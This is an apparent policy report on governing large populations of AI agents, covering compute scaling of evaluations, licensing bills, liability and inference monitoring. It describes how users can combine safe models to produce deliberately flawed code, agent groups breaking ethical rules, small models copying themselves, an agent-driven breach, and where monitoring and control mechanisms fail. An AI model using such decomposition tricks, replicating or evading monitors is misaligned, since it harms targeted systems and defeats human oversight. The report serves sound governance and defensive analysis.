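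### How scores change with compute

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents completed more hacking tasks when testers raised the limit on tokens. About 8% of the short hacking exercises were solved only when the agent had at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

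The size of the effect varies greatly by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budgets with larger ones on five other benchmarks, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
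| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam. Answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't.

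The evidence suggests that test scores don't greatly understate the danger of weak agents, because newer models gained the most from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. A 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop would probably level off sooner still. The best open-weight models may gain more from larger budgets. If they trail the frontier by six or seven months in cyber skills, then those of late 2026 are roughly as capable as the frontier models of spring 2026, which made good use of large budgets.

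An operator also can't always replace one long run with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed number of tokens among several attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer in one go, and least on tasks where each action changes the agent's environment, such as hacking a network. On a long task, a thousand agents with 50,000 tokens each therefore can't replace one agent with 50 million.

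An operator who doesn't care which targets it compromises may do better with many short attempts than with fewer long ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, the short attempts would use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. A particular well-protected target might still need the long attempts. A single score at either budget would not reveal this tradeoff. AISI's partner Irregular, a security company, recommends reporting the cost per success, which is a better guide to what a large population could do than the success rate alone.

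### Gains that do not come from the model

Compute is one of several things that can make an agent more capable after its developer has tested it. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements non-model gains and divide current ones into three types. Inference gains come from using more compute on a task. Systems gains come from better scaffolds, tools or specialised fine-tuning. Asset gains come from something the tester lacked, such as a secret list of software flaws, unpublished biological data or special hardware.

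Asset gains can happen inside a population. In the Hugging Face breach, one agent used a credential it found on the shared message board. A test of that agent alone would have measured its ability without the credential. Goemans and colleagues were mainly thinking of governments and their classified data, and they admit that the size of these gains is hard to estimate from outside.

They also describe changes that may matter more later, including models that keep learning after release and the "diffusion effects" of wide deployment, such as one flaw spreading everywhere or failures cascading between agents. Diffusion effects are the hardest for a developer to anticipate. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for inference gains, where performance follows fairly regular curves, but even the current effects of diffusion are difficult to measure. Agents may also fail to coordinate,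 come into conflict or collude, and a tester who runs one agent by itself can't observe any of this.

The objection that the base model still sets the limit has some merit. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra compute supports it, and Goemans and colleagues also say that better base models multiply the benefit of complex scaffolds. They reply that more people can do harm as widely available models improve. This reply is most convincing for abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level, such as breaking into poorly protected hospitals. It is less convincing where defenders also use frontier models, because the level an attacker needs keeps rising. Goemans and colleagues want to add to model testing rather than replace it, though they expect model testing to become relatively less valuable as gains from other sources grow.

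### Safe models in combination

Testing models separately can also miss what they do together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a user who wants something that a frontier model refuses to produce and a weak model can't. The user gives the frontier model the difficult part of the job, which looks harmless by itself, and gives the weak model the easy part that the frontier model would refuse.

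One experiment tested whether models could write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model didn't help, so the gain came from combining different strengths. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. These models are now old, and another AI model graded the results, but the reasoning doesn't depend on either fact.

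This trick therefore gives 10,000 copies of one weak model no advantage, but it may help weak agents a lot if they can send questions to a frontier model. Evaluating the frontier model alone would not reveal the problem, because that model never produces anything harmful.

More recent work finds that groups can behave worse than their members even when nobody intends harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a software team. The groups met business goals better but broke ethical rules more. Agents working on narrow parts of a job lost sight of the rules for the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar risk when one agent delegates a task to another, even though each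 behaves well alone.

The cause may be partly organisational. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own job and none looks after the safety of the whole system. Putting one agent in charge of safety and writing a safety specification for the system most reliably brought teams back to the behaviour of a single agent. A company could do this, but a population of agents run by 5,000 separate operators has nobody to put one agent in charge.

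Two papers also prove that safety tests on individual agents cannot guarantee a safe group. In the proof from *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a harmful goal requires two abilities at once and each of two agents has only one of them, so neither can reach the goal alone but together they can. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about groups. It also shows that no general procedure can predict, even for a single agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. These proofs don't show how often real groups of individually safe agents become dangerous.

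### The conditions testers work under

Many evaluations fall short of AISI's procedure. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said in July 2026 that they had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single access point with other testers, and its rate limit kept them from running large evaluations. If such an access point allowed a million tokens a minute, five full-length attempts at each of AISI's 71 exercises could take up to 17.75 billion tokens, or about 12 days, before any test of several agents together.

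Money and access are further obstacles. One company wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Outside testing also depends on developers' goodwill, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and proposes three standard levels, from use of the model alone to full access to its parameters.

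OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally can't see data on how people use a model, which is among the best evidence for predicting its behaviour. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead, but when OpenAI tried this, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

### What single-agent tests still do well

Single-agent tests are good at finding dangers that need only one agent. They are also repeatable, so testers can compare models released a year apart. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and expert probing for severe but very rare harms, because a simulation of ordinary use would hardly ever include them.

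Single-agent tests can also reveal something about populations. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a step that one agent always fails will probably stop 10,000 copies too. That inference is safe only if testers give the agent plenty of tokens, many attempts and a way to check its progress. AISI is trying to define a minimum token budget for each test, beyond which a model gets no further, so that testers can tell an incapable agent from one that ran out of tokens.

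Such a test is affordable for small open-weight models, which anyone can run without a developer's permission or rate limits. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 3,000 one-hour attempts at the hardest step of an attack would cost $3,000 to $6,000. If all of them failed, the success rate would probably be below 0.1%. An operator who could make 10,000 attempts might still get up to ten successes, so testers would need to base the number of attempts on the likely size of the population.

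## What does licensing each model miss?

When a dangerous-capability evaluation gives a worrying result, the developer now mostly decides what to do about it. Per-model licensing would give that decision to a regulator, who could block the release or attach conditions to it. But the licence would go to the developer, who may have no part in what thousands of operators later do with their copies of the model.

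### How a licence would work

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, contains most of the steps. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer of a covered model would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A substantial modification would require a new review.

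A full licence would also impose conditions that continue after release. For example, a regulator might approve a model only for use on the developer's own servers, and require the developer to watch for misuse and report serious incidents. The regulator could withdraw approval if the developer broke a condition, or if new evidence showed the model was more dangerous than the tests suggested. The developer would then have to stop offering the model.

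### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI and be able to revoke licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill based on part of the idea. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

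President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models, but it rules out using this arrangement as a mandatory licensing scheme. By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer.

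The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, relies more on disclosure. Developers would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and the government could halt the deployment of higher-risk models (Kyler, *Legislation to control AI is promising*, 2026). Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November but had not released the text a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The revision would leave stronger state laws in place and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)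 reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Transformer notes that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would not have to meet any before release.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

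Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which may help the sponsors, but a new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Which provisions reach deployed agents?

The July text of Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers some harm from models in use, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's use and deployment as well as its development. But the harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model", as under California's SB 53. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June did not require a single incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That wording was better suited to harm from large populations of agents, although the draft left most companies that deploy AI outside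 its direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported.

Two other bills deal more directly with what happens after release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tracking, verifying and controlling agents that operate without human supervision.

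| Proposal | Effect after a model's release | Would it cover agents running on a small open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Incident reports; power to halt deployment | No, unless further training took the model above 10²⁶ operations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers liable for unintended actions | Doubtful, since the proposal is aimed at frontier AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a system | No, since training must cost over $100 million and the system must earn its operator at least $500 million a year |
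| American AI Security Act | New review after a substantial modification | Only if the Commerce Department's rules cover the model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for controlling agents | Possibly, because the standards would be for agents rather than models |

The 10²⁶-operation count includes "any subsequent substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An operator modifying the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would have to add about 138 times its original training compute to reach that figure.

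### Five thousand operators and one model

Suppose that 5,000 firms help people appeal against decisions by a national benefits office. Each firm has downloaded the same small open-weight model, modified it to suit its clients and set up 20 agents. The office can decide 200,000 appeals a week and used to receive 150,000. The 100,000 agents each add one appeal a week, so the total rises to 250,000 and the backlog grows by 50,000 a week. After 20 weeks, a million appeals are waiting, and someone who has wrongly lost a disability payment must wait five weeks longer than before. This is well short of a catastrophe, but the same legal problems would arise if the agents were overloading a system whose failure would be more dangerous.

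If the model needed a licence, its developer would hold that licence, and the firms would need their own only if the law treated each modified copy as a new model. In that case, a team that spent 30 days on each copy would need 411 years to review them all, and 100 teams would need about four. Under a rule like the one in the American AI Security Act, most of the copies would become legal because the government had missed its deadline. A regulator could sensibly exempt minor modifications, since most are harmless, but the firms' copies would then get no review.

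It is also possible that nobody broke a license condition. The developer released the model the regulator had approved and reported its safety tests accurately. The firms filed genuine appeals for real clients. A tester who examined one of the modified copies would find an agent that fills in forms well.

Revoking the licence would end new downloads from the developer and cooperating hosting sites, but the firms would keep the copies they already have. Suppose instead that 1,500 of the firms used the model through the developer's servers. Revocation would cut off their 30,000 extra appeals a week, but the office would still receive 220,000 a week and the backlog would keep growing. The backlog would stop growing only if revocation reached at least half of the firms and they could not switch to another model.

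### Who is responsible?

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If any one firm had never used an agent, the backlog would have grown by 49,980 a week instead of 50,000. Every firm can therefore truthfully say that the delay would have happened anyway. An opinion article in Social Europe argues more generally that the law is built around an actor, an action and a resulting harm, but no single actor produces the effects of many interacting agents.

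The article's main example, the Hugging Face breach, doesn't illustrate this very well. Many agents took part, but OpenAI had launched them all and set their tasks. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is already suing the company over the attacks. Many agents are much less of an obstacle to a lawsuit than many operators. If one operator ran 60,000 agents to flood the benefits office, the authorities would have an obvious defendant once they had identified that operator.

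Courts can sometimes divide responsibility. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by the drug DES to seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't show whose pills her mother had taken. A court could divide the cost of the backlog among the firms according to how many appeals each filed. But the DES manufacturers had sold a harmful drug, while each firm here did something lawful and often useful. Each firm's share would also be small. If the delay caused $50 million of harm, the average firm would owe $10,000, which might not cover the cost of suing it.

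Duties on deployers avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to prove which deployer caused which harm. A law could require any business whose agents use a public service to keep records of their activity, name a person who can stop them, and pause them when the service declares that it is overloaded. A firm that ignored the order to pause would be breaking the law even if it had filed only a few appeals. Thousands of small businesses would bear the cost, and the authorities would need some way to find them, such as registration.

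Current federal proposals put little of this burden on deployers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act's requirements are lightest for companies that only use AI tools built by others. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the July version would still let states regulate deployment, so they could do more.

Making developers liable would help most when the harm comes from a shared flaw. If a defect in the base model made all 100,000 agents cite the same nonexistent law, the developer would be a common cause and a single defendant, although it could still blame a firm's modifications. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions would help much less with the backlog, since the agents did what their operators wanted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators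 proposed a broader duty of care for AI firms. That duty might cover the backlog if a court decided that a firm should have foreseen the overload and taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

### What a licence can do well

Licensing is most useful before a developer releases a model's parameters, because a regulator can still affect every future copy. The regulator could allow the developer to host the model but not publish the parameters, or require six months of hosted use first. Either condition would keep every copy under the developer's control while the developer learned how people used the model. In the benefits example, a licence that allowed only hosted use would have made all 5,000 firms use the model through a single company, but the licence would also have had to require that company to monitor their combined activity.

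Delaying a model's spread is also valuable. A population of agents depends on its base model, and small differences between models can matter a great deal. In replication tests by Air and colleagues, one small Qwen model sometimes copied itself, while another of similar size never did. Keeping a model like the first from spreading for a few months would give defenders time to fix the flaws it could exploit. It would also limit a replicating population more than acting against individual operators afterwards.

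Licensing a model has less benefit if a comparable one is available elsewhere. Many of the strongest open-weight models, including the Qwen and Kimi families, come from Chinese companies, which could publish the models' parameters without an American licence. Congress could restrict American businesses that host or use such models, but MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would cover only government devices and purchasing. Per-model licensing is therefore better at slowing the spread of models clearly ahead of the alternatives than at controlling populations of weaker agents.

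### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. Goemans and colleagues say this approach covers a company's internal policies, safety staff and reporting channels, and that stricter versions require the company itself to get authorisation. The FRONTIER Act already takes this approach in part, because its heavier duties depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI over the past 36 months.

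The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for regulating companies. A licence required only for release would not have applied to the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would not have applied, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. A company-wide duty to investigate warning signs and report them to senior staff would have applied from May, when the first sign was seen.

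This approach works best when a few large companies control what happens. Goemans and colleagues concede that it works poorly for open-weight models and when responsibility is spread among many parties. They also warn that authorisation could protect established companies from competition and that companies could comply only on paper. A stricter proposal, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, shows how hard it would be to include small operators. It would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. But it does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Depending on how broadly the term is defined, the Act could cover all 5,000 appeals firms or none of them.

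### Regulating the deployed system

A regulator could instead examine the model together with its scaffold, tools and permissions. This would test the whole system that will act in the world, and the business that built the system knows about additions that the model's developer may never see. Goemans and colleagues suggest that such businesses should run their own evaluations when their system is much more capable than the base model, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity.

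But there are far more systems than models, and Goemans and colleagues admit that the ones that matter would be hard to find. Testing each system separately would also have the same main weakness as testing models, because every appeals firm's system could pass. Regulating systems would be more useful if most of the firms bought the same scaffold from one supplier. That supplier could see the total number of appeals and change the software for all its customers, even if the model's developer could do neither.

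### Regulating autonomous operation

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person must step in. The developer or deployer would submit a list of the actions the agent can take, a maximum length for an autonomous action sequence, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If sequences of up to T − 1 actions had proved very safe in practice, a regulator could allow T. The agent would count its own actions and shut down at the limit.

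This would apply to weak and strong agents on the same terms, regardless of how much computation went into them. Osogami also recognises that several parties may run the same agent without knowing about one another, and that each extra copy makes it more likely that one of them finds a dangerous loophole.

A regulator would have weak evidence because it could never observe more than a tiny fraction of an agent's possible action sequences. An agent that can choose among ten actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. As Osogami acknowledges, a long sequence is not always riskier than a short one. One agent may safely take 500 steps to tidy a spreadsheet, while another needs only three to send money to a criminal. A malicious operator could also remove the counter from an open-weight agent, although the authorities could punish operators they caught.

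For agents that work together, Osogami would count their linked actions as one graph, so that an operator could not avoid the limit by dividing a long job among many agents. A central controller could keep this count, and agents without a controller would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. The appeals firms' agents would be even harder to cover, because they never exchange work. If the limit is 100 actions and each appeal takes 30, every agent stays within the limit while the backlog grows by 50,000 a week.

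## Can populations of agents be seen from the computing they use?

Running an agent's model on a computer leaves records such as bills, traffic logs and sometimes the text itself. Inference-level monitoring means searching these records for dangerous activity. It could reveal a population of individually unremarkable agents, which a licence or a training-compute threshold could not. But how much anyone can see depends on whose computer the model runs on.

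### What each layer shows

| Where the model runs | Who can observe it | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a model provider's servers | The provider | Tokens, tool calls, timing, the account and often the content | Agents that the same operator runs elsewhere |
| On chips rented from a cloud company | The cloud company | The customer, the number of chips, hours of use, network traffic and power | The model, the prompts and the number of agents |
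| On a privately owned machine | The owner | Everything | Outsiders see almost nothing |

Model providers have the best view. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that all four count the tokens used in every request and link each request to an account. They count cached tokens and reasoning tokens (those a model generates before it answers) separately. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to look for abuse for 30 days. Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI lets some customers keep their content out of its logs. A provider that began to suspect a group after three months might therefore have only the last month of the group's messages, or none.

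A cloud company can't easily tell how many agents are running on the chips it rents out. Suppose a customer runs an 8-billion-parameter model on a chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, which leaves 125 for the agents' histories. If each token of history needs 0.13 megabytes, the chip can hold about 480 agents with 2,000 tokens each, or three agents with 262,000 tokens each. A customer who rents 1,000 of these chips could be running 3,000 agents or 480,000, and the memory would be nearly full in both cases.

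Power use is currently no more informative. Data centres have electricity meters and chips report their own consumption, but no provider in Ansari's review offers a measure of the power each request uses. Ansari also warns that any method that recognises powerful AI by the computation it uses will go out of date as algorithms improve, as will a training-compute threshold.

The operator of a private machine holds all its records. Ansari notes that there is no shared system for monitoring open-weight models that people run on their own hardware.

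### From records to a suspicious group

Suppose one operator runs 20,000 agents through 100 accounts at a provider that has a million accounts. To find this population, the provider would first have to link the accounts. They might share a payment method, a company registration or unusual instructions to the model. But such links can mislead. Hundreds of unrelated researchers may use accounts that one university pays for, and a reseller may serve thousands of customers through a single account.

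The provider would then look for accounts that behave like agents. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, already does this. Its *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains that each month the company classifies every API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) as agentic, human or mixed. According to Tom's Hardware, it combines seven signals into a weighted score. The three signals the company has named are how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly one request follows another.

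By this measure, agents overtook humans in token use on 6 February 2026, and by the end of September they were using about seven times as many tokens as humans. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys accounted for 76% of the 790 trillion tokens OpenRouter processed in October, up from 8% a year earlier. In September, output and reasoning made up only about 1% of agentic tokens but around 12% of human ones, because agents use most of their tokens for rereading.

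These figures allow a rough estimate of how many agents were running. If 1% of October's agentic tokens were output, agents wrote about 6 trillion tokens that month. An agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would write 134 million in a month, so it would take about 45,000 such agents to write that many. But agents spend much of their time reading and waiting for tools. If they write only a tenth of the time, about 450,000 would have been running on average, which is a fairly modest population for such a large token total.

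The classification is a limited way to find dangerous groups. One key may serve a single agent or thousands, and one operator may hold many keys. A person may also have started the automated task, as Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026) points out. OpenRouter's report gives no error rate for the classification. The totals are also uncertain because some of the traffic in the mixed category presumably came from agents, and that category's token use grew 4.7-fold between February and August, by Tom's Hardware's calculation.

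OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* put its share at roughly 1% of global inference when it handled about 28 trillion tokens a week. By October it handled more than six times as many, so its share may have changed. Its customers use open-weight models heavily, and Assodigitale's *dal 6 febbraio gli agenti AI consumano più token degli esseri umani* (2026) cautions against applying OpenRouter's figures to other providers. The published totals combine frontier and weaker models, so they do not show how many sub-frontier agents are running.

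Most importantly, agentic behaviour is now normal, so it is weak evidence of harm. If half of a provider's accounts are agentic and every harmful account is among them, learning that an account is agentic only doubles the chance that it is harmful. To flag a group, the provider needs more specific evidence, such as thousands of sessions with the same target or a sudden increase in usage across linked accounts.

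A person would then have to review the group and decide what to do. This step can fail even with excellent records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems, yet OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks after the first internal sighting to connect them with the intrusion. Once a provider is convinced, it can act quickly. Ansari reports that Anthropic's policy allows it to slow, suspend or close an account. Because the agents depend on the provider's servers, closing all 100 accounts would stop all 20,000 agents.

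### The base-rate problem

Harmful accounts are probably rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 100 of the provider's million accounts are harmful. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 99 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless accounts. The provider would have to review about 10,100 accounts, of which fewer than one in 100 would be harmful.

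In general, if a fraction b of accounts is harmful, s is the detector's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged accounts that are harmful is:

sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

When b is very small, reducing false alarms helps far more than raising sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add just one harmful account to the list, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would remove about 9,000 harmless ones. The last column of the table assumes that each review takes half an hour:

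| False-alarm rate | Accounts flagged | Share that are harmful | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 1% | 5,050 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% | 550 hours |
| 0.01% | 199 | 50% | 100 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviews would take one full-time employee about two and a half years. A large company could manage that once, but the provider would have to repeat the search regularly. If it suspended accounts without reviewing them, it would cut off about 100 innocent customers for every harmful account it stopped.

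A second test can shorten the list of flagged accounts. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, only about 289 accounts trigger both, of which 89 are harmful. But the same innocent behaviour often triggers two tests. A company that processes invoices overnight might trigger one test for heavy use and another for regular timing. If half of the first detector's false alarms also trigger the second test, almost 5,100 accounts remain and fewer than 2% are harmful.

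Harmful accounts are much easier to find when one operator controls them. If reviewers check the original 10,098 accounts in random order, they will reach the first of the 100 harmful ones after about 101 reviews on average. If all 100 belong to one operator, reviewers may then find the rest through links between the accounts, which would cut the search from 5,050 hours to about 50. If they belong to 100 unconnected people, reviewers have to go through nearly the whole list. Monitoring is therefore better suited to a large population under one operator than to scattered misuse, if the provider can link accounts reliably.

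An uncoordinated population presents a different difficulty, because it may contain no harmful accounts. In the example of the 5,000 firms that overload a benefits office with appeals, a perfect detector of malicious customers would flag nobody. The provider would have to notice that many customers' agents were sending work to the same office, which it could do by counting appeals across all its customers, without judging whether any customer was suspicious. But if only 1,500 of the firms used its servers, it would see 30,000 of the 100,000 extra appeals a week.

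### How mature are the tools?

Ansari rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it runs. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the records are true, and seven restrict what the system can do. The scale has four stages, from a commercial version in use at a major provider to an idea that exists only in academic work. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

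Fifteen of the twenty have commercial versions in use, including token accounting, account identity, output filters, rate limits and ways to shut off a customer. Two need a few more years of integration, two need substantial research, and power monitoring is speculative. These ratings show only that providers already sell the underlying technology, much of which they built for billing and preventing ordinary abuse. Token counts help guard against agent populations only if someone combines them with other accounts' records and looks for groups.

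The review also considers who might want to defeat each mechanism. It combines three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who modifies a model. A deployer is whoever runs the model for others to use. Coverage falls steeply as the adversary becomes more capable:

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
| User with medium capability | 6 |
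| User with high capability | 3 |
| State-level deployer | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective against a capable state-level deployer. Nearly all of them rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the platform, which in this case is the adversary. A government that ran a million agents in its own data centre would also control the logs. Modifying a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a provider's external controls may survive.

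The result for low-capability users is more relevant to a criminal who rents access to a hosted model, but it probably overstates the protection against populations. Ansari asked whether a mechanism works against a type of adversary, not whether it can find a group. An output filter may stop a careless user from getting instructions for a weapon, but it won't react to 20,000 agents whose messages are each harmless on their own.

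The ratings are also judgements based largely on product documentation from May 2026, and they do not measure how often a mechanism succeeds. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreeing with the first on five and differing by one step on the other two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. The broad finding that monitoring technology is widely available seems sound, but seven ratings are too few to establish how reliable the other thirteen are.

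### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies see little of what their customers' agents do, but they can find out who the customers are. Banks already have "know your customer" duties to verify a new client's identity, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Ansari cites Egan and Heim, who want the US government to impose similar duties on companies that provide computing for advanced AI. In later work that Ansari also cites, Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf.

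In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. But the reporting requirement would not have covered a foreign customer who ran 100,000 agents on a finished model, because that involves no training.

Ansari points out that extending such checks to inference is harder. A few big customers rent many chips for months to train large models, while inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Each of the 5,000 appeals firms could run its 20 agents on a single rented chip if the agents' histories averaged no more than about 45,000 tokens. A rule for customers with at least 1,000 chips would therefore miss all of these firms, and extending it to every customer would also cover students and hobbyists who spend a few dollars.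 Checking some of those customers could cost more than they pay.

Identity checks are most useful after something else has raised suspicion. If a bank traces fraud to a rented server, the cloud company can tell investigators who rented it and what else that customer is running. The checks are less useful when agents run on stolen accounts, because the verified customer is then a victim. They also do not reveal whether a legitimate company is running 10 agents or 10,000.

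### Privacy and the law

Reading what people ask an AI model is much more intrusive than recording that a company trained one. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice and unpublished source code. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring inference is less developed than the technology. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to collect no more than they need. A provider would struggle to justify keeping every prompt for years in case a dangerous population of agents appeared.

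The base-rate problem strengthens this objection. If the provider read the content of all 10,100 flagged accounts, it would intrude on about 100 innocent customers for each harmful one. Customers who feared this might move to services that keep no logs, which would make monitoring less effective.

A provider could examine content only when less sensitive records give it good reason to. The three signals that OpenRouter names can all be checked without reading prompts. A provider could use timing, volume and account links to select a few groups, then require approval from a senior employee or a court before reading their messages. In the earlier example, adding a second independent signal cuts the list to 289 accounts, so most customers' messages would remain unread. But even the size of a request can reveal what sort of work a customer is doing. Antoine Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow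 traffic*, which summarises a study of OpenRouter data, says that requests involving code routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, far more than most other kinds.

Counting across all customers is even less intrusive. A provider needs the total, but not any applicant's name, to discover that a benefits office is receiving 30,000 extra appeals a week. It would still have to process some content by machine to recognise the appeals.

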